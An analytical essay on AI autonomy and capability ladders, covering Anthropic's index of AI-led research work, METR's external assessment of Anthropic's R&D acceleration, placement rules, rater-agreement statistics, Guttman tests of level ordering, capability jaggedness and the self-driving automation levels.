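This is a fairly good autonomy ladder because each level specifies what both parties do. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is the hard one to judge. Suppose a researcher asks Claude for an experiment, rejects the first two versions with detailed comments, and accepts the third. One rater could call the comments close direction and choose AL3, while another could call them course correction and choose AL4. Epoch AI admits that its ratings are "quite subjective".

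### How Anthropic got to 26 percent

Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its own R&D, sorted them into a task tree (a branching classification of kinds of work), and had Claude models rate them. It found that AI led 26 percent of the work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 percent in February. None of the work had reached AL5. Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that AI was collaborating on over 90 percent of the research.

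If that last figure counts everything at AL3 or above, then at least 64 percent of the work was at exactly AL3 and less than 10 percent was below it. So in a typical piece of research at Anthropic, AI did large chunks of the work and a person made the decisions.

With a random sample of 15,000 tasks, sampling error would shift the share by only about 0.7 percentage points either way. Errors in the ratings could matter much more. Suppose careful human raters would have put 20 percent of the tasks at AL4 and 70 percent at AL3, but Claude wrongly moved one in ten of the AL3 tasks up to AL4. The reported share at AL4 would then be 27 percent, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

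Splitting tasks more finely can also change the share that AI leads. A task at AL3 might consist of four parts, two at AL4 and two at AL2. AI leads none of the work if the task is counted whole, but half if the parts are counted separately.

The way tasks are weighted can also change the level a system is placed on. If AI leads on 26 tasks that would each take a person an hour, and people lead on 74 that would each take five hours, AI leads on 26 percent of the tasks but less than 7 percent of the hours. Neither measure accounts for a task's importance, and one decision about what to train next may matter more than writing a thousand scripts.

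A subtler problem is that AI changes which tasks people do. If AI leads 10 tasks out of 100 and makes small experiments so quick that researchers add 20 more tasks, which it also leads, its share rises to 25 percent, although nothing has changed in the original 100. Something like this seems to happen at Anthropic. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one researcher told METR, the organization behind the time horizon, that staff used to skip some experiments because coding each one took a day or more, and that AI now lets them test many more ideas. A fixed task list such as Epoch AI's avoids the problem but goes out of date. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarize results, a task that could disappear if AIs have other ways to inform one another.

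The index also describes what Anthropic's staff hand over to Claude, which may be less than Claude could do. In that respect it resembles an adoption ladder. A jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months could come from better models, from people learning to trust existing models, or from both. People have already begun to extrapolate from the 26 percent figure, and they should know which of these caused the jump.

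### Placement rules

Anthropic reports the share of its research at each level rather than placing its research as a whole on one level. Most ladders assign each system a single level, which can depend more on the placement rule than on the system.

Take a system with these ratings on ten abilities, from best to worst:

$$5,\;5,\;4,\;4,\;4,\;3,\;3,\;2,\;1,\;1$$

The system is at level 1 by its weakest ability, 3.5 by its median (halfway between the fifth and sixth ratings), and level 5 by its best. Each placement correctly applies a rule to the same results. The mean, 3.2, isn't a legitimate placement on an ordinal scale.

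The median has a problem of its own, because there is no level 3.5. A cleaner rule sets a share *q* of abilities and finds the highest level that the system reaches on at least that share:

$$L(q)=\max\{\ell : \text{share of abilities rated } \ell \text{ or higher} \ge q\}$$

| Share of abilities required | Level of the example system |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 2 |
| 70% | 3 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 5 |

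Small differences in the rule's wording matter when a system reaches a level on about half the abilities. The system reaches level 4 on exactly five of the ten abilities, so it is at level 4 if the rule requires "at least half" and at level 3 if it requires "most", as Google DeepMind's grid does.

Which rule is right depends on what someone wants to know:

- **Can it work without people?** Use the weakest ability, provided the job really needs all ten. A system that plans superbly but forgets its instructions by the afternoon still needs a person watching it.
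- **Could it do serious harm?** Use the best ability among those that could cause the harm. Someone who wants to break into a computer network won't care that the model is poor at social cognition.
- **How does it compare with last year's system?** The median will do, as long as the list of abilities stays the same.
- **How much will it change an industry?** None of the three is much use. What matters is the share of the work at each level, weighted by cost or time, which is roughly the form of Anthropic's index.

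The rules also respond differently to progress. Suppose the next version of the example system raises its three lowest ratings to 4 and changes nothing else. Its weakest rating jumps from 1 to 3, its median goes from 3.5 to 4, and its best stays at 5. If the developers had instead raised all the middle ratings to 5, the weakest rating would still be 1. A forecaster who uses the weakest ability should therefore expect long periods of no apparent progress, followed by sudden jumps. A forecaster who uses the best ability will see the system reach the top of the ladder early, after which its level can't show further progress.

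Two forecasters who agree about every ability can easily give dates years apart for "level 4" because they use different placement rules, and then think they disagree about AI. A question about a level needs to state its placement rule as clearly as its deadline.

### Keeping the whole profile

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single level of the company's earlier ladder with ten faculties, and they set out a three-stage procedure for rating a system on them. Publishing all ten ratings is the obvious way to avoid losing information.

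First, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate one faculty at a time, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so the system can't have seen the answers in training. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and access to tools. Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty and plot the ten percentages together.

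Burnell and colleagues want every estimate to be reported with its uncertainty, which has at least three sources. The tasks may be poor or too alike, they may measure something other than the intended faculty, and the same system may give very different answers when it repeats a task. Burnell and colleagues also prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they concede that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it. This dependence was the difficulty with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

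For now this is a plan. The paper profiles three hypothetical systems, and the tests have large gaps in metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition. The paper also in effect reintroduces a placement rule by singling out systems that beat the median person on all ten faculties. This is the weakest-ability rule with a threshold at the 50th percentile. The paper's reason is that a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty is likely to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

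*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 other researchers, compares AI with a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points, and adds up the scores. A total of 100 percent stands for AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

Adding up scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. GPT-5's total was 57 percent, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and nothing for storing long-term memories. A system that earned 5.7 points on each of the ten abilities would have the same total, but it would have no outstanding strengths and could store some long-term memories. The total is safe to use only because the ten scores appear next to it. A total of 57 percent also doesn't mean that 57 percent of the work of building AGI is done, since the last few points may be the hardest.

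Burnell and colleagues list this score among existing efforts that they think don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The lack of comparisons seems the more serious problem, because the "well-educated adult" standard is an assumption until someone tests a few hundred such people. But Hendrycks and colleagues scored real systems, and a forecaster can't do much with a better profile until someone fills it in with systems' scores.

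### Would another rater agree?

Every placement so far depends on somebody's judgment, so it matters how often two raters agree. The simplest measure is the share of tasks that both rate the same, but it can be very misleading. In February, when AI led under 1 percent of Anthropic's work, a rater who answered "AI doesn't lead this" every time without looking would have agreed with a perfect rater on more than 99 percent of tasks.

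Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic in psychology and medicine, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if each rater assigned ratings at random in their own overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the lazy rater gets 0.

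Here is an invented check of a rating like Anthropic's, with a person and a model judging whether AI led each of 100 tasks:

| | Model: AI leads | Model: AI doesn't lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: AI leads | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Person: AI doesn't lead | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The person and the model agree on 86 tasks, so *p*<sub>o</sub> is 0.86. The agreement expected by chance is 0.20 × 0.26 + 0.80 × 0.74, or about 0.64. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.61, which is respectable by common rules of thumb. Even with a decent kappa, a headline number can be quite uncertain. Here, the person disagreed with the model on 10 of the 26 tasks it labeled as led by AI.

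When a scale has six levels instead of two, people often use a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between AL1 and AL5 as worse than one between AL3 and AL4. Choosing the weights means assuming distances between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't define.

Epoch AI's post, OpenAI's five levels and DeepMind's original grid all came without a figure for agreement between raters. For Anthropic's index, the useful comparison is between Claude's ratings and those of people who know the work, because two Claude models could agree almost perfectly by making the same mistakes, such as taking a confident summary of a task as proof that the AI had led it. A constant bias would distort the trend less than the level. A rater who is always somewhat generous would still have seen a steep rise between February and August, but only if the same rather than a different rater judged both months with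 the same instructions.

Staff aren't a perfect standard either. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how employees used the company's models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In earlier research, METR had found it hard to get calibrated answers from such surveys. It agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

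### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside check on Anthropic's account of itself came in November 2026, when METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. This measure is continuous, so METR did not need to assign levels to tasks.

METR's staff worked on the Anthropic evaluation from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, and data on computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa notes that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

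Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

Part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. In METR's main analysis, scores after October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for this lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's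 earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, though it was very uncertain, that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up by October, and it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest of these. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and that messier work might not have sped up as much.

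This result is compatible with the 26 percent but doesn't confirm it, because the two figures measure different things. If AI took over 26 percent of researchers' hours completely and left the rest unchanged, the same people would work only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work it doesn't lead, or improve the choice of experiments. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even if they were right, research as a whole would speed up by less, because researchers who write code faster still have to wait for training runs.

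METR's work also shows that placing a system is awkward near a boundary. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

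METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The estimate is near 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say with confidence which side of 2 the company is on, and it is more honest to publish the estimate and its range than to publish only whether the company is above or below 2.

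### What outsiders can and cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative for their conclusions about risk, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe where the important redactions were, but readers still have to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

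The company's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a safety evaluator should be especially reluctant to spread methods for speeding up AI research. But the same reason could be used to withhold almost any embarrassing fact about the research, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text is dangerous rather than embarrassing. METR's right to flag redactions helps, because readers at least know that the public benchmark analysis is only part of the case.

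There is still a fair amount that people outside the company can do:

- They can apply Epoch AI's scale to its public task list and see whether they get the same ratings.
- They can test released models, as Kinniment and colleagues at METR did in November.
- They can compare a company's statements over time, and occasionally an evaluator can compare the public version with the private one.

None of this lets outsiders reproduce the 26 percent figure, because the tasks are Anthropic's internal work and nobody outside can rate them again. Outsiders also can't see in time what unreleased models are doing. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic having made one large jump, with the release of its Mythos model, and otherwise having kept to its old pace. The scores of internal models make that explanation much less plausible, and they raise the estimated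 acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Companies have started to release more data about their models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first phase of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published OpenAI's record the month before. Labs rarely share such data, and the two curves give forecasters a continuous measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of who led a task. But the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, and outsiders can't check the points on the curves.

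Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor measures such as the index. The evaluators could draw a few hundred of the 15,000 tasks, rate them without seeing Claude's ratings, and publish the kappa while keeping the tasks secret.

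## Whether the levels are reached in order

A system's level, such as Level 3, is most useful to a forecaster if it also shows which levels the system has passed and which comes next. This is true of a cumulative ladder, where any system that reaches a level also meets the conditions of all the lower ones. Some ladders are cumulative by definition, but on others the order is a prediction that may turn out to be wrong.

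### Order by definition

Cotra's levels of adequacy, parity and supremacy come in order almost automatically. At parity the AIs alone outproduce the humans alone, who can't produce less than nothing. The AIs must therefore be producing something, and that is all adequacy requires:

$$Y_A > Y_H \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; Y_A > 0$$

Supremacy comes after parity only if we assume that humans do at least as well with AIs as without them. This is usually true, because people can ignore a tool that doesn't help. At supremacy the AIs alone outproduce the mixed team, so under this assumption they also outproduce the humans alone. But suppose a team makes 50 units together, while its AIs would make 60 alone and its humans 80. That team has reached supremacy without parity, because its humans and AIs mostly get in each other's way.

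The definitions fix the order of the levels only within a sector. Cotra's six milestones consist of three levels each for AI research and AI production, so there are 20 possible orders overall. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra favors the order in which AI research goes all the way to supremacy, and the resulting AIs, which can learn new skills from far less data, then take over mining, chipmaking and the rest of production. A forecaster could instead expect automated chip factories to reach adequacy before AI research reaches supremacy, which the definitions also allow.

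### Order as a bet

OpenAI's order is a prediction, and such a prediction is more likely to be right when each level is a means of reaching the next. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay from Second Thoughts, describes such a sequence in self-driving cars. Engineers can't find out how their cars handle windblown trash until the cars can stay in a lane, and the cars won't cover enough miles to encounter many emergency vehicles until they can handle the trash. Any company would probably run into these problems in much the same order.

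OpenAI's levels don't depend on one another so clearly. When the list came out in 2024, the researcher David Manheim objected that its entries were distinct applications of AI rather than levels, and he suspected that the list was mainly marketing. Plenty of people who can't solve doctoral-level problems can work for days on someone else's behalf, so an agent need not be a reasoner. Many grocery stores, taxi companies and factories employ nobody with a doctorate, so an organization may not need reasoners either. Manheim argued that, for all anyone knew, the next model might be an organization that couldn't innovate, or an innovator that couldn't work independently for days.

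The human examples show that people can have some of these abilities without the others. They don't show that the same will be true of AI, and OpenAI might have had good reasons to expect its models to gain the abilities in the listed order. But by late 2026 something close to Manheim's innovator existed. AI had proved famous open problems, including the two conjectures that Genewein and colleagues list, while AI agents were still unreliable in open-ended work. One model, GPT-6 Astra, set a record with its result on prime numbers but had middling scores on automating work and on the exam for AI agents.

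Whether this breaks OpenAI's order depends on how strictly one reads the levels:

- If Agents only have to keep working for days on some kind of task, general-purpose models had probably reached Level 3 by March 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at this AI safety organization describes giving models an hour or two's worth of written guidance and some reminders. The models then did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on each of two software projects. The proofs came later in the year, so the published order survives.
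- If Agents must be reliable enough to do open-ended work unchecked, AI became an innovator first.
- If Innovators only have to "aid in invention", the protein-folding program AlphaFold arguably qualified years before any agent could work for days.

Manheim was right that nothing guaranteed the levels would be reached in order. But nobody can tell whether they were without first setting the thresholds for each level, and someone who sets them after seeing the results can get either answer.

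### Guttman's test

In the 1940s the social scientist Louis Guttman developed a way to check whether a set of yes-or-no items is cumulative. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000) gives the example of a pupil who can subtract, who should also be able to add but may not be able to multiply yet.

To apply the test to a ladder, write 1 if a system meets a level's condition and 0 if it doesn't. On a perfectly cumulative ladder every row is a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s, so the number of levels a system has reached also reveals which levels they are. Here are five invented systems:

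| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

System C has reached three levels, so its row should be 11100. It is actually 11010, which is wrong in two places. The coefficient of reproducibility measures how well the order fits the whole table:

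$$\text{reproducibility} = 1-\frac{\text{errors}}{\text{responses}} = 1-\frac{2}{25}=0.92$$

If we swap Levels 3 and 4, the rows become 10000, 11000, 11100, 11110 and 11111. There are no errors, so the coefficient is 1. These systems perfectly fit a cumulative ladder in which Level 4 comes before Level 3, the reverse of the published order.

The usual procedure, as Linacre describes it, begins by sorting the columns from the item most people pass to the item fewest pass. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to know whether any order works. A forecaster checking a published order should keep the columns in that order. Three systems meet Level 4 and only two meet Level 3, so sorting would swap the two levels, and errors would then be counted against the new order instead of the published one.

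The conventional pass mark for reproducibility is 0.90, so the wrong order passes. One reason is that easy levels raise the coefficient. Adding a sixth level that all five systems meet would raise it to 0.93 without providing any evidence about the order.

Another statistic, the coefficient of scalability, corrects for this by asking how much better the ladder does than simply guessing the more common answer for each level. For Levels 1 to 5, that guess is right for 100, 80, 60, 60 and 80 percent of the systems, or 76 percent on average. With the formula in CSUN's *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a university handout, the result is:

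$$\text{scalability}=\frac{0.92-0.76}{1-0.76}\approx 0.67$$

The extra easy level would leave this figure unchanged. But a common pass mark for scalability is about 0.60, so the wrong order passes again. Statisticians also define scalability in several ways. Linacre finds that two of these definitions produce very different values, and thinks such coefficients are of little use for judging data. For a ladder, looking at where the errors occur is more useful. Here they all come from one system and one pair of levels, which strongly suggests what to change.

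### Why one company's history isn't enough

If systems A to E are successive models from one developer, and each keeps the abilities of the one before, then the perfect fit after the swap was inevitable. When successive models never lose an ability, the table will be perfectly cumulative if its columns follow the order in which the models gained the levels, whatever that order was.

A single history can still contradict an order published beforehand, and a match is some evidence for that order. For OpenAI's list, a match would be weak evidence. OpenAI already thought it was close to Level 2 when the list came out, so it was really predicting only the order of the last three levels, and a random ordering of three levels has a one in six chance of being right. A match also wouldn't show whether AI has to develop in that order or whether OpenAI chose to work on things in that order.

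That requires model lines from separate developers. Suppose a second developer's models have the same rows as A to E except for the third, which is 11100. Its models reached Level 3 before Level 4, while the first developer's reached Level 4 first. No single order of the levels now fits all ten systems. Yet the coefficient of reproducibility has improved to 0.96, because there are only two errors in 50 responses, whichever of Levels 3 and 4 is placed first.

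Forecasters should therefore look for a pair of systems where one meets Level 3 but not Level 4 and the other meets Level 4 but not Level 3. One such pair would show that the order isn't universal, as long as neither result is a fluke. Agreement between developers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they hire each other's staff, copy each other's methods and train their models on much of the same text.

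### The common factor

If a single ability determined how well a model did at everything, sorting levels by difficulty would be enough to make most ladders cumulative. Models would pass the easier levels first, apart from some noise near the boundaries. Several studies have found something that looks like this ability.

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models tested on them. Models that rank higher on one benchmark strongly tend to rank higher on others, but there are many exceptions. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.73, and it was almost as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79). If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks will rank nearly one in four pairs of models in opposite orders.

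Researchers also look for a common factor by finding the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models. This sum, called the first principal component, explained about half the variation in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Even across six creative domains, one factor explained 81.5 percent of the variation in 83 models' scores in *AGC-Bench* (2026), and leaving out a domain hardly changed the figure.

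*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure, with the first component explaining 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. In human intelligence tests, the first component typically explains 40 to 60 percent. But the single factor in AI models may be splitting into more than one. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and only 64 percent among models released from September 2024 on, when developers began training models to reason at length. If the split is real, it would weaken the case for ladders, but the later group contained only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor.

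These correlations could also arise because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Any two abilities that both improved over time will look related, even if neither depends on the other. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies, for example, rise together because both increase with age.

Epoch AI's post distinguishes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability underlies all the others, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for all of it. The two worlds produce similar benchmark tables, but in the deep world the order of a ladder's levels would be stable across developers, while in the contingent world a company could change the order by spending its money differently.

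The same post finds a little evidence for the contingent world. The second-largest component, after the general one, separates models that are good at operating computers and doing office tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models at one end are all Claude models, while GPT-5 is at the opposite end. With suitable thresholds, Anthropic's models might reach an agent level before a mathematics level and OpenAI's might do the reverse, which would rule out a universal order. But the component is only borderline significant, and all the models in the comparison are now old.

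### Jaggedness

Even a strong common factor doesn't mean that tasks get harder for AI in the same order as for people. The factor describes how models differ from one another, whereas jaggedness is how one model's ability varies between tasks that people find similarly hard. All models could share the same jagged profile, in which case a ladder could be perfectly cumulative but in an order that people wouldn't expect from their own experience.

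Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for AI. In one of them, the player opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. The models had a record of all their earlier moves, while the human participants had none. On the easy picture version, the eleven humans averaged about 0.96 out of 1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41, with scores that varied widely across three identical runs. GPT-5's score in a picture version rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. On text alone, the best models matched or beat the human participants in all three tests. Most people would rank keeping track of boxes well below doctoral-level science, and a ladder based on that intuition would have put the levels in the wrong order for these models.

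The largest gap comes from a Redwood Research author, who compared METR's task suite with software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. In March 2026, the author estimated that models' time horizon was about 20 times longer on these tasks than on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of about 4 and now considered well over 100 plausible. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' work, the horizon seemed to be two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

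METR measured a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks, while a third to a half of it is 4 to 6 hours. A ladder with levels for day-long, week-long and month-long tasks would therefore place the model at the top for one kind of work and below the first level for another. The multipliers are one researcher's rough estimates, and the 12-hour figure is also very uncertain, but an error of a factor of two would not close the gap.

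The gap exists because a model can write its own tests and keep improving its work until they pass. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests reveal many of them and it can try again. This method helps less when the hard part is having ideas. On a hard AI research task whose results were also easy to check, the models that had done months of software work made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They were poor at coming up with ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each. The researcher thinks this kind of judgment is improving much more slowly than the general ability to act as an agent.

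This suggests that levels should specify the kind of work as well as its length or difficulty. An AI system can reach "completes month-long software projects that come with good tests" before "runs a two-day research project well", even though the second sounds easier.

### An order found in agents' failures

One can try to derive the order of the levels from how AI systems fail, instead of guessing it. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* at Surge AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI models. They simulated an online retailer of computer parts, with customers, orders and support tickets, and had models work there as customer support agents. Experts with customer support experience designed 150 tasks, and an AI judge graded the results against detailed rubrics that people had written.

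Ritchie and colleagues then sorted the failures into five levels:

1. **Tool use.** Asked for high-priority tickets, GPT-4o entered "high" in the field for a ticket's status, although there was a separate field for priority.
2. **Planning.** Two models had to find everyone who had ordered a recalled product. They searched the orders straight away with the product's name where its ID number belonged, instead of looking up the number first.
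3. **Adaptability.** Several models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled as one word. They got no results and reported that the shop didn't carry it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed that something was odd and searched another way.
4. **Groundedness.** Kimi K2 Turbo knew from its instructions that the year was 2025, searched for orders from 2024, and then presented them as orders from 2025.
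5. **Common sense.** A customer wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived. GPT-5 read the message but didn't realize that this was a return.

Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels and stronger ones at the last two. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40 percent of the tasks in December 2025. Nova 2 Pro completed 27 percent, up from 4 percent for its predecessor. Ritchie and colleagues think such jumps suggest that targeted training can fix problems at the lower levels.

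The design of the tasks could have produced much of what looks like a cumulative ladder. A model that can't search the database never reads the refund message, so it has no chance to misunderstand it. Ritchie and colleagues observe that weaker models rarely reached the point where common sense was the main obstacle. GPT-4o might have been able to recognize a return. Finding out would require testing each ability separately, for example by giving every model the customer's message and asking only whether it describes a return.

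Ritchie and colleagues left counting the failures at each level to future work, so there is no coefficient of reproducibility to report here either. They also wrote the levels after seeing the failures, so the order has not yet predicted anything. They warn that "model development is not strictly linear", since the abilities overlap, reinforce one another and develop in parallel, and that even the best models sometimes make basic mistakes with tools. They recommend the hierarchy as a way to diagnose what is wrong with an agent. It seems well suited to that, because a developer whose model fails at tool use needs different training data from one whose model lacks common sense, whether or not all models reach the levels in the same order.

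### Driverless cars

The self-driving levels are an older ladder, and the car market has already tested their order. Three of them matter here:

- **Level 2:** the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time.
- **Level 3:** the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver can look away but must take over when the car asks.
- **Level 4:** the car does all the driving under certain conditions and deals with its own failures, so it doesn't need a driver there.

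In *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard maintained by the engineering body SAE International, systems at Levels 3 to 5 all perform the complete driving task. Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in who has to step in when something goes wrong. Although the first version of the standard, from 2014, stated that the levels imply no particular order of market introduction, many people have read the numbers as a timetable.

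Mercedes initially followed the order of the levels. Its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, won approval in Germany at the end of 2021 and reached Nevada and California in 2023. Drivers could watch videos while the system was on, and Mercedes accepted responsibility for accidents. But it worked only in highway traffic jams, in daylight and good weather, at up to 64 kilometers per hour, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 快科技. Drive Pilot cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany, or $2,500 a year in the United States, and few drivers had much use for it. Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026. In November its technology chief said that the company would improve its Level 2 systems and then go straight to Level 4.

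Other carmakers have retreated from Level 3 too. 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) reports that BMW plans to stop offering it in the 7 Series, and that Stellantis shelved a Level 3 system it had declared ready in 2025 but never sold. Mercedes and BMW may return to Level 3, since Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade press, describes them as leaving it only for the time being.

Level 4 taxis have meanwhile spread. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities with Waymo's driverless service in September. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas and cited Bloomberg's fleet estimates, which total at least 3,600 cars in the ten largest. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found in the state regulator's data that Waymo completed 1,528,823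 driverless rides in California alone that month, or about 357,000 a week. Nearly half of the miles Waymo's cars now drive there are without a passenger, so the ride count overstates the service's efficiency, but it does show that Level 4 is in everyday use.

Level 4 taxis arrived before Level 3 cars became common, even though Level 4 is technically harder, because Level 3 is a bad product for its price. The carmaker takes on the legal risk and has to prove that the system can handle rare emergencies, while the buyer still has to sit behind the wheel and gets only some free time in traffic jams. A Level 4 taxi saves the whole cost of a driver. Level 3 cars are still uncommon, so a forecaster who in 2021 was waiting for them to spread before expecting Level 4 taxis would have failed to predict the taxis.

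The ladder is still cumulative in one sense. On the streets where it operates, a Waymo car does everything Level 3 requires, since it drives unsupervised and never needs to hand over control. The levels still rank what cars can do, but they did not forecast the order in which people would buy or ride in them. The order also depends on the product. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4 now, while Mercedes is selling Level 2 systems and expects Level 4 production cars only after 2030. The arrival date of "Level 4" therefore differs by years between taxis and family cars.

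## How dates are attached to levels

OpenAI set no dates for its five levels, but its product releases can be used to roughly date the first three. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on September 12, 2024. It released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, on July 17, 2025. The best-fitting straight line through these dates spaces the levels 480 days apart, which puts the fourth level, Innovators, in early January 2027 and the fifth, Organizations, at the end of April 2028.

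If an extra level for assistants that can run short errands were inserted between Reasoners and Agents, and AI were said to have reached it on January 1, 2025, levels would be only 299 days apart on the new line. With no change in AI itself, the forecast for Organizations, now Level 6, would move 11 months earlier, to late May 2027.

The choice of curve can distort a forecast even more. OpenAI took 652 days to go from Chatbots to Reasoners and 308 days to go from Reasoners to Agents. If each later gap had shrunk by the same proportion, Organizations would have arrived in February 2026, and every level of an infinitely long ladder would have been reached that April. A trend needs a quantity that rises by measurable amounts. The numbers on a ladder are only labels, so any line through them partly reflects how someone chose the levels.

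### Extrapolating the 26 percent

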